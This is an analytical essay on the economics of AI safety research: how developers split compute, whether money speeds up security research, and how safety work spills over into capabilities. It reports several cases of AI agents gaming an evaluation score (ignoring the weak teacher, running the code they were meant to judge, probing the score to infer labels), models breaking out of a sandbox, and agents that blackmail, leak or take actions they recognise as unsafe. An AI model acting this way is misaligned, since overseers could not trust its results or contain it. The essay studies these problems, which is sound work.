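In the model, the regulator has a fixed budget of services that customers can lose, and a unit of service counts the same in every month apart from a small discount. But people usually value an extra unit less when they already have a lot. If AI makes customers much richer over the 18 months, losing some services near the end might hurt them less than losing the same amount at the start, and safety research could reasonably come later.

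Gan counts no hazard after the endpoint, reasoning that an expert-level AI still under human control could help keep its successors safe. This makes late safety findings nearly worthless, because little hazard remains for them to reduce. If the hazard continued, late research would be worth more. Gan finds that this would slow the shift from safety to customers but not reverse it, as long as the productivity of safety research is constant.

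Learning depends on the share of compute that safety researchers get, not the amount. The developer's total compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so a 5 percent share contains eight times as many chips at the end as at the start, yet the researchers learn no faster. This would make sense if each new generation of models needed larger experiments to study, but much less so for a team that was short of chips to begin with. If the part of learning that depends on compute grew with the square root of the total, growth in compute would make safety research more productive at the same rate that it makes customer compute more valuable. The two effects would cancel out, removing one of the main reasons to start early.

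The assumption about shares seems the weakest of the three. AI agents now do part of the research and run on the same chips, so a safety team with eight times the compute can also run many more agents.

### Growth models that favour safety later

Economic models of growth over decades or centuries tend to predict the opposite timing, with safety taking a larger share of research as society gets richer. Matt Clancy surveys several of these models in his newsletter New Things Under the Sun. In a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones, inventors choose between technologies that raise consumption and technologies that save lives. As people get richer, another purchase adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes more valuable, so research gradually moves toward safety. As some evidence that this is already happening, Clancy points out that drugs and medical devices have risen from around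 2 percent of US patents to over 10 percent.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth in that model competes with safety for researchers but isn't dangerous in itself. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, larger economies are also more dangerous, so a society can spend more and more on safety and still face growing danger for a while. Faster growth can still be the safer option, because it shortens the period in which people have dangerous technology but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

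Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model produces a curve of this kind. At first people accept every risky technology, and the yearly hazard rises. Once they are rich enough, they give up more and more potential consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. The chance of long-run survival is above zero only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises a 65 percent chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

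These models conflict with Gan's less than they first appear to. The growth models describe how much safety a society will want to buy as it becomes richer over generations. Gan asks how one developer should divide its chips during a single transition that takes 18 months at full speed, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months. The growth models are more useful to a government setting its research budget for the next fifty years. They give little reassurance to a developer that expects its most dangerous model next year, because its customers may not become rich enough by then to change their minds about safety.

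Some growth models also support starting early. Clancy describes a 2012 paper by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which firms choose between improving fossil fuels and improving renewable energy. Most customers use fossil fuels at first, so inventors earn more by improving those, and renewable energy falls further behind. The longer a government waits to tax fossil fuels and subsidize research on renewables, the more it costs to redirect inventors. Clancy suggests that the same could apply to aligned and unaligned AI. This mechanism differs from Gan's. Early spending helps by redirecting other people's research, so it would help even if knowledge gained later protected just as well.

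### Where the inputs come from

Gan assumed these inputs or took them from other people's judgments, and says the results aren't estimates. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan chose the starting shares, the tenfold gain in research productivity, the square roots, the equal split between state and step risk, and the concentration of danger in the second half. The growth in compute roughly matches Anthropic's recent spending, but Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers, and spending on chips isn't the same as the number of chips.

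The most important input is σ, the productivity of safety research. Gan notes in the companion paper that nobody has measured it in units of hazard, so Gan inferred it from an estimate by the AI Futures Project. The group judged that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each developer's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated this system as a twelve-month pause at the start, and chose the σ that makes such a pause produce a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. A cap and a pause are different policies, so the value of σ depends on one group's opinion about the cap and on Gan's analogy between the cap and a pause.

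Modest changes to that opinion change σ a lot. It would be 0.060 if the pause cut the chance of catastrophe only to 50 percent, and 0.117 if the pause cut it to 30 percent. Across that range, baseline knowledge at the endpoint would be between 1.1 and 2.1. Raising safety's share to 20 percent by reducing customers' share would increase it to between 1.6 and 3.2.

Some results in the worked example don't depend on the value of σ. The endpoint moves to month 20.1 whether safety research is highly productive or useless. For any constant σ above zero, the developer ends up with 1.5 times the baseline knowledge if the compute comes from customers, or about 1.67 times if it comes from capability research. These ratios depend on the assumed returns to compute. If three quarters of the usual learning needed no dedicated compute, instead of half, quadrupling the safety share would speed up learning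 by 25% instead of 50%.

How much the extra knowledge protects depends entirely on σ. If σ were a quarter of its baseline value, the three stocks of knowledge would be 0.39, 0.58 and 0.65 instead of 1.55, 2.33 and 2.59. At a given pace, the final model would then be 68 percent as dangerous in the baseline as it would be with no safety research, 56 percent if the shifted compute came from customers, and 52 percent if it came from capability research. Moving the 15 points of compute would still improve the order in which the developer learns things, but more than half of the danger would remain.

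## Can more money buy security understanding sooner?

Gan's model assumes diminishing returns, so a developer that doubles the share of its compute spent on safety learns only about a fifth faster. Whether real returns are similar depends on what is holding researchers back. There may be too few trained people to hire. Some experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished, and some problems don't appear until models become more capable. A finding may also go unused because nobody has time to act on it.

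### Higher pay or more researchers

Spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, used this identity to show that a research budget can grow without producing more research. If the supply of scientists can't grow, employers with new money can only hire from one another, and the whole increase goes into wages. A field that spends $3 million on ten researchers could double its budget and still have ten researchers, now earning $600,000 each instead of $300,000.

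In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee looked for this effect by comparing federal research spending with scientists' wages in a US household survey. Romer recounts that federal research spending rose by 11 percent relative to GDP during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, but mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. A general boom in engineering would probably have raised pay in both groups, so the difference supports Goolsbee's explanation.

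If the government had employed every physicist and spent its research money only on their pay, 11 percent more money at 6.2 percent higher pay would have bought only about 4.5 percent more of their time. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Firms without government money also had to pay their scientists more, which crowded out some of their own research.

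Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen later found that a 10 percent increase in public defence research raised private research investment by 4.3 percent, as summarized by the American think tank ITIF (2019). Their result appears to conflict with Goolsbee's but doesn't refute it, because part of the private increase could be higher wages rather than more researchers or equipment.

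The supply of scientists does grow eventually. Romer reports that the number of PhDs US universities awarded each year in natural sciences and engineering rose from about 12,500 in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995. Foreign students accounted for most of the increase. But a doctorate takes four to eight years, while the whole transition in Gan's model takes 18 months, so a funder on that schedule has to rely mostly on people who are already trained.

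AI developers are less exposed to this problem than the employers Goolsbee studied, because salaries made up most of the research spending in his data. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent less on staff than on research compute in 2025. But safety research usually needs less compute per person than capability research, so a shortage of people probably raises the cost of safety research more.

### The price of changing subject

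The quickest way to get more safety researchers is to persuade other AI researchers to switch. The best evidence on what this might cost comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money, typically $2 million to $3 million, for a narrow topic such as treatments for opioid abuse. Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched each topic, then looked at who applied. Scientists whose work was further from the topic were less likely to apply, and larger sums attracted more applicants. Comparing the two effects gives an estimate of how much more money it takes to attract scientists whose work is further from the topic.

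Scientists valued avoiding a change of one standard deviation in research direction as much as a fourfold increase in the funding they could expect. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a fairly small move. In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The projects within one standard deviation of that virologist's average next step include a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. Most outsiders would put all of these in the same field.

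Myers (2019) estimates in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, more than any common NIH grant provides. He also compared scientists who had submitted equally good proposals but had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to the target topic. Both effects faded after four to five years, which would disappoint a medical funder but is long enough for most plans in AI.

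Switching research topics is probably cheaper in AI than in biomedicine. A biomedical laboratory may have to replace instruments that cost over $100,000 each, while someone who moves from training models to attacking them can keep the same chips and much of the same code. An AI company can also reassign its staff, whereas NIH applicants choose their own topics. But someone who is excellent at training models may know very little about how thieves get into a data centre, and may not want to learn.

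The pattern of who responds first probably does carry over. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) shows that researchers' decisions to apply depended much more on similarity to their past work than on the amount of money. The first applicants to a new safety fund are therefore likely to be people already doing something close to safety research. They may be the best people for the job, and Myers found that more productive applicants might more than make up for the extra cost of targeted grants. But some of them would have done similar work without the grant.

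Funders also need trained people. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new philanthropic money could take years to spend because there aren't enough people to assess proposals. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of technical staff had held back its safety grants, but also that surprisingly few excellent projects were ready to fund. Some grantmakers respond to the lack of projects by writing one up themselves and pitching it to possible founders, as *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes, but this takes even more of their time.

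### AI agents on an open safety problem

If the limit is a shortage of people, AI systems might do some of the work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment, partly done through an Anthropic fellowship program, in which AI agents worked on an unsolved safety problem. IFP cites the result as 97 percent for the agents and 23 percent for two human researchers.

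The problem is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can provide the answers. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(score with weak teacher − weak teacher's own score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's own score)

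The first score is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's answers, and the third is its accuracy after training on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent with correct answers. A method that recovers 0.23 of the gap gets the strong model to 64.6 percent, and one that recovers 0.97 gets it to 79.4 percent.

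Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their code and findings, and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had the advantage of starting with the humans' code and results, and they worked far more hours in total than two people can in a week. They could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so they could partly use the test for practice. The researchers had only tuned known methods, so 0.23 isn't the best that people could do. Even so, raising the score from 0.23 to 0.97 for $18,000 is a very good use of a research budget.

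The agents' methods worked less well outside the original test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic describes this idea as the agents' most effective, although it recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original study, not 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied it badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's judgments.

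The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks and disqualified the results, but had not predicted any of them.

Agents mostly shift the shortage of people to evaluation. They can try hundreds of ideas on a problem that has a reliable score, but people have to design the score, look for cheating and decide whether the winning idea means anything. Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck, and says that most alignment problems are much less neat than the one it chose.

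### Experiments that depend on earlier results

Suppose a project needs 20 experiments that take two days each. If they are independent, a team with 20 machines can finish in two days. If each one depends on the result of the last, the project takes 40 days however many machines the team has. If half are independent and the other half must run in sequence, a bigger budget can cut the time to about 20 days, but not much further.

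The other way to save time is to choose better experiments, and AI models have become good at this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill with eight open-ended AI research tasks, including some on training language models and one on making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, runs the experiments one at a time on a single chip, for up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

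Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it could finish the 40-day sequence of experiments in about 17 days without extra machines. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

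All the tasks come with a fast and reliable score, which safety researchers often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks and retested two older Claude models. The models' efficiency roughly halved, though four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely. Both models built their own tests. The stronger one often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test, while the weaker one mostly reused its training data and often got misleading results.

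Some of the models' weaknesses matter more for safety than for capabilities. The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. If a safety researcher mistakes noise for progress on a defence, the developer may rely on that defence until someone breaks it, whereas the next training run would probably reveal the same mistake by a capability researcher.

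Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either. Most of the good work by both models and experts combined or adapted existing methods, as a lot of useful safety research does.

Money can speed up a sequence of experiments by paying for more thinking between them. Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results. It became about 1.4 times as efficient and cost 53 percent more, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero.

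Extra agents help less if they all have the same idea. When Wen and colleagues gave their nine agents no particular starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches and progressed more slowly. Giving each agent a vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or reweighting its training data, mostly fixed this. The researchers say that thousands of agents could in principle do months of work in hours, but this would require far more than nine promising directions.

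A grant's size and length may also affect how fast people work. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academic researchers how hypothetical grants of random size and length would change their plans. Larger and longer grants made the researchers less concerned with speed, apparently because much of the rush in science is to win funding. Hypothetical answers are weak evidence, but a funder who wants an answer this year should probably not assume that a bigger grant will bring it sooner.

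### Problems that only stronger models have

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox. If OpenAI had spent ten times as much in 2023 on checking whether its models would do this, it would mostly have learned that they weren't capable of it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents, according to IFP. IFP also describes the release of Claude Mythos as a significant jump in what models can do in cybersecurity. A jump like that can give researchers a set of new problems at once.

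Researchers can prepare by studying substitutes. In the weak-to-strong experiment, a small model takes the place of humans and a larger one takes the place of a superhuman AI. But Wen and colleagues warn that ideas that work on small models may fail on large ones, and vice versa. Reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed in their experiment because the models were too weak, but they might work on better models. Someone who ranked research directions by those results could drop the right one.

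AI researchers also can't study a stronger model until it exists, but they can shorten the time between its arrival and the first useful findings. If a developer produces a new model every four months and needs six months to understand each one, it falls further behind with every model. It could catch up by spending more to cut the six months to three, or by slowing down to one new model every eight months. If much of the work has to be done in sequence, the first option may be impossible at any price.

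Money spent before the model exists can still help. It can pay for secure test environments, monitoring tools and staff who know how to use them, so that researchers can start studying the model as soon as it exists instead of two months later.

### Findings that nobody has time to act on

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software than to fix them. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, or about 22 open reports for every fix (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). Some reports may have been too recent for anyone to have dealt with, and the ledger may be missing some fixes, but neither seems likely to explain most of a gap this large.

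Spending more on finding flaws would add to the backlog of unfixed ones. If maintainers can fix 10 flaws a week and reports rise from 10 a week to 50, the backlog grows by 40 a week, and maintainers may fix many minor flaws before they reach the most dangerous one. Paying someone to sort the reports by severity would help more than paying for another 50 reports, and paying for repairs would help most.

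The same could happen inside an AI developer. A safety team might discover that a model behaves badly in certain long tasks, but if the engineers who could retrain it are busy with the next model, the discovery doesn't make the developer any safer.

In the wider economy, the delay between research and its use can be very long. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) finds that extra federal spending on non-defence research raised business productivity in the long run. The gains typically came 8 to 15 years later, as Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. An AI developer can change its own models much faster than an economy can adopt a new technology, so this figure is no guide to the delay in AI. But it does show that a study that counts only papers or discoveries can miss most of the delay.

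### What a larger budget can bring forward

More money speeds up security research most when the question is about an existing model and researchers can score each attempt and run many at once. It helps much less when the answer depends on a long sequence of experiments or on a model nobody has trained yet.

| Question | What more money buys | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Which known jailbreaks still work on a released model? | Many agents testing attacks at once | People to check the results |
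| Why did a model break out of its sandbox? | Better choice of experiments | Experiments that depend on earlier results |
| Will a much more capable model hide its mistakes? | Tests and trained staff, ready in advance | The date when that model exists |
| Can a thief still copy the weights? | Searches for weak points, and repairs | Engineers' time to close the gaps |

The first question could be answered in days. A large budget might halve the time needed to answer the second. The safety budget can't change when the third is answered, and cutting capability research would delay the answer.

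Where the resources should come from depends on the question. New money, or compute that customers give up, is enough for the jailbreak question, because the model already exists and researchers only need more attempts. For the question about hidden mistakes, taking compute from capability research delays the answer, but it gives researchers more months with each model before its successor arrives, which new money does not.

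A developer that spends its whole safety budget on agents searching for flaws will get a long list of flaws. If it spent part of that budget on people to check and fix the flaws the agents report, it would find fewer flaws but probably make its models safer.

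## Does safety research also speed up capabilities?

Spillovers are gains in capabilities that come from safety research, or gains in security understanding that come from capability research. The comparisons so far have left out the first kind. For example, a safety team may invent a training method that makes models more useful, which brings in customers and helps pay for more chips. In the other direction, capability researchers may build a model that fails in a way nobody has seen before, which gives security researchers a new problem to study.

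### Training models on human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many goals nobody can write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons instead. A person watches two short clips of an AI's behavior and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the AI learns by trial and error to do what that model rates highly. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the AI did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it some new and complicated behaviors.

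The method was meant to make human oversight practical for the most advanced systems by reducing the time it takes people. Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, also saw it as groundwork for more ambitious schemes, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. These schemes also need to learn a reward from limited human judgments.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models, with people comparing two replies instead of two clips. Without further training, a language model mostly continues whatever text a user types. Feedback training makes it much more likely to answer the user's question and less likely to insult the user. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

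*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) compares such methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so without those systems there would be no nuclear threat. Similarly, a chatbot that abused its users would have attracted far less money and attention than ChatGPT did. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) extends the criticism to much of alignment research, which Nielsen thinks speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities despite the researchers' good intentions.

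### How much did it speed things up?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work by arguing that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He added that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to accelerate AI, so the capability gains they cause by accident should be a small part of the total. He also argued that holding the method back might even have backfired, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

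Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. He compared that impact to $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

Christiano called the figure unreasonable, but the two were partly discussing different things. Habryka meant total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of that, which Christiano could accept. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly toward human-level AI. If RLHF accounts for half of that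 effect, Habryka's estimate for the method itself is four to eight weeks.

All of these numbers are guesses. Some evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for hostility to users in early 2023. Habryka took it as a sign that the next best training method couldn't produce a viable product. His interpretation would seriously weaken Christiano's claim that training on examples of good conversations was nearly as good, but it depends on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

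If someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, early work on it did little harm, but it also did little good unless safety researchers used the head start. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models, so researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. He worried less about harm from RLHF than about harm from safety-minded people helping to train language models at all.

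RLHF probably sped up AI by weeks rather than years, and it probably helped safety research less than its inventors had hoped. It was also unusually commercial for safety research. Companies have their own reasons to pay for methods that make a product usable, so a funder who cares about security can usually leave that funding to them.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer can also spend a safety budget on capabilities without inventing anything like RLHF, if its safety tests mostly measure capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for such tests. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They blamed this practice partly on companies seeking good publicity and researchers seeking grants, and partly on the habit of calling whatever a safety team publishes safety research.

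Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so the researchers could use a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine the results into a single capability score. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and −100 percent means the reverse order.

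| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Replies that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to users' tricks | −31% |
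| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behavior in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

On every test, a higher score means a safer model. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first five tests in the table track capability at least as well as a typical capability test does. QuALITY and GPQA are listed as safety tests because researchers had used them in experiments on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check. Around half of all the safety tests were strongly correlated with capability.

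Sometimes the problem is in the formula. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

where c is the model's confidence in an answer and p is how often answers given with that confidence are right. Only the first part measures whether the model knows how much it knows. Take two models whose confidence is always exactly justified, one right 60 percent of the time and the other 95 percent. The first part is zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475. A developer could therefore report a fivefold improvement in "calibration" just by training a more accurate model. When Ren and colleagues used only the first part, the correlation with accuracy fell from 96 to 20 percent.

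These correlations across finished models show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, but they aren't evidence that safety research made any model more capable. The danger for a budget is that if a funder rewards a developer for its TruthfulQA score, the developer can earn the money by training a bigger model.

Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that won't go away as models grow, and using tests where greater capability alone can't raise the score. Holding the model fixed while comparing safety methods also helps, but they say researchers have often dropped such rules once a test became popular. Even with a fixed model, safety research can improve capabilities. For example, the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak teacher's answers. A method that works would help people supervise AI and also make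 the model better at the task.

### Newer models and AI agents

*Safetywashing* tested models that are now old, mostly by having them answer questions rather than carry out tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 as agents that use tools. It measured capability by general knowledge and GPQA, a test that had counted as safety research two years earlier.

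More capable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models. They were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios (−0.44), and hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When Wang and colleagues extended the two safety comparisons to about 40 models, the correlations became −0.16 for the office scenarios and 0.34 for jailbreak resistance. Both changes could be due to chance, so these results don't establish that capability makes agents safer or more dangerous in general.

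Who trained a model seems to matter more than how capable it is. Among models with similar capability scores, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leak rankings and more than half in the jailbreak rankings. Each company contributed only a few models, but differences this large between developers are hard to explain if safety simply comes with capability. Similarly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that training aimed at safe behavior made agents less vulnerable by much more than general improvements in capability would predict.

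Small samples can mislead. Among Wang and colleagues' first seven models, those better at recognizing harmless actions as harmless were more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The scoring can also mislead, because AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so weak models can score well. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, had the best score.

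The opposite problem arises when a test measures what a model could help a malicious user do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might rate as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon. Some of the danger also seems to come from how models behave rather than what they know. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 tests and finds that agents repeatedly recognize an action as unsafe and take it anyway. Several of the tests give early evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

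### Does safety research need stronger models?

AI companies often argue that they have to build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen thinks they are right about alignment in the usual sense of getting a particular system to respect human values.

Christiano's experience supports them. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about a hundred, which no amount of extra safety funding in 2020 would have fixed.

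Nielsen objects that building better systems also produces much more capable systems that nobody has aligned, so researchers gain the knowledge at the same time as the danger appears, or later. The companies' argument shows that safety researchers should have access to the strongest existing model, and perhaps that somebody should eventually build a stronger one. But it doesn't show that anyone should build it sooner, since waiting gives researchers more time with the current one.

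Gan's case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the endpoint can serve as a rough test. At full speed and the usual safety share, researchers know as much by the endpoint as in the baseline, but they learn more of it late, and the chance of catastrophe is 78 percent instead of 75. So even if capability research helps safety researchers, a developer can't count on their findings arriving in time.

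The test results above also count against the companies' claim. More capable models got better at avoiding misconceptions, but they also became more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Equally capable models from different companies also differ in how safe they are. If building stronger models were enough to teach developers how to make them safe, those models should be about equally safe.

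### How much spillover would cancel the shift?

In the earlier example, a new way to steal weights appears in month 12, three months before the defence. Suppose that the attack needs a more capable model. The developer has a constant 100 units of compute, of which capability research gets 50, and safety research now goes from 5 to 10. On Gan's assumptions about returns, the researchers learn 1.21 times as fast and find the defence in month 12.4.

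Let χ be the fraction of each safety unit that also advances capabilities. If χ is 0.2, ten units of safety research do as much for capabilities as two units of capability research. The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of x + χs, where x and s are the units going to capability and safety research. If capability research gives up the five units, the threat arrives in month

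12 × √[(50 + 5χ) / (45 + 10χ)]

The numerator includes 5χ because the original five safety units also had spillovers. If customers give up the units instead, the 45 becomes 50.

| Fraction that advances capabilities (χ) | Defence arrives, if capability research gives up the units | Defence arrives, if customers give up the units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days before the threat | 13 days after |
| 0.2 | 2 days before | 17 days after |
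| 0.3 | The same day | 18 days after |
| 0.5 | 4 days after | 21 days after |
| 1 | 13 days after | 29 days after |

The defence comes first only if capability research gives up the units and less than about 30 percent of each safety unit spills over into capabilities. That threshold is very sensitive to the dates, so spillovers decide the order only when the race is already close. If the defence had originally been due in month 14, the same shift would put it first at any spillover up to 100 percent, while a defence due in month 16 would come too late even with no spillover.

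Capability gains from safety research matter less for the length of the gap. The developer was initially exposed for three months, and that gap would shrink to between two and four weeks even if each unit of safety research advanced capabilities as much as a unit of capability research. For the gap to stay at three months, each unit of safety research would have to advance capabilities as much as 16 units of capability research if the safety budget came from customers, or 19 if it came from capability research.

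An ordinary safety budget is unlikely to average that much, but a single project might. On Habryka's figures, RLHF was worth about $5 billion of AI investment. Dividing by 16 gives a little over $300 million, and the early research surely cost much less. The $5 billion figure would be much lower if other companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, which is why Christiano and Habryka argued about that question at length. A funder worried about spillovers should probably shift time from estimating the average to looking for the one project that could become a product.

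### Choosing a share before the spillover is known

A regulator may have to set the share of compute for safety research before anyone knows how well that research works. Gan examines this problem with 13 sets of assumptions, which vary in such things as how productive safety research is, whether old findings lose some of their value, and whether danger continues after the endpoint. In three of the 13, a fifth of each unit of safety research also advances capabilities. The regulator picks one constant split of compute for all 13, and customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

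Gan compares the chance of catastrophe under this split with the chance under the best constant split a regulator could choose if they knew which assumptions were true. In the ten cases without spillovers, the difference is at most 0.15 percentage points, or 0.28 if customers can lose more. With spillovers, it reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research no longer needs after the endpoint, and 4.9 points if they can't use any of it.

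Without spillovers from safety research to capabilities, ignorance does so little harm because the unknowns change how much protection a budget split provides, but barely change which split is best. How much customers lose under each split is known from the start. Spillovers change that loss, because better models reach customers earlier.

Most of the 5.9 points come from a missed opportunity to do more safety research, rather than from damage done by the spillover itself. If customers can use the freed compute, the chosen split leaves capability research at 50 percent and raises safety research to 14.5 percent. With that split, the spillover brings the endpoint forward by only about six days and raises the chance of catastrophe from about 58 percent to just under 59. But finishing even slightly early is valuable to customers, who get 95 percent of the compute after the endpoint instead of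 35.5 percent. A regulator who knew about the spillover could have used that gain to offset the compute customers would lose to more safety research, and lowered the chance of catastrophe to about 53 percent.

In this exercise, learning whether safety research has spillovers would remove all 5.9 points, while learning whether it is unproductive would remove none. Gan considers only constant splits and one spillover size, which nobody has measured, so the exact figures don't mean much. The finding that uncertainty about spillovers hurts a regulator more than the other unknowns do seems more reliable, since it also holds when Gan varies the model's other inputs.

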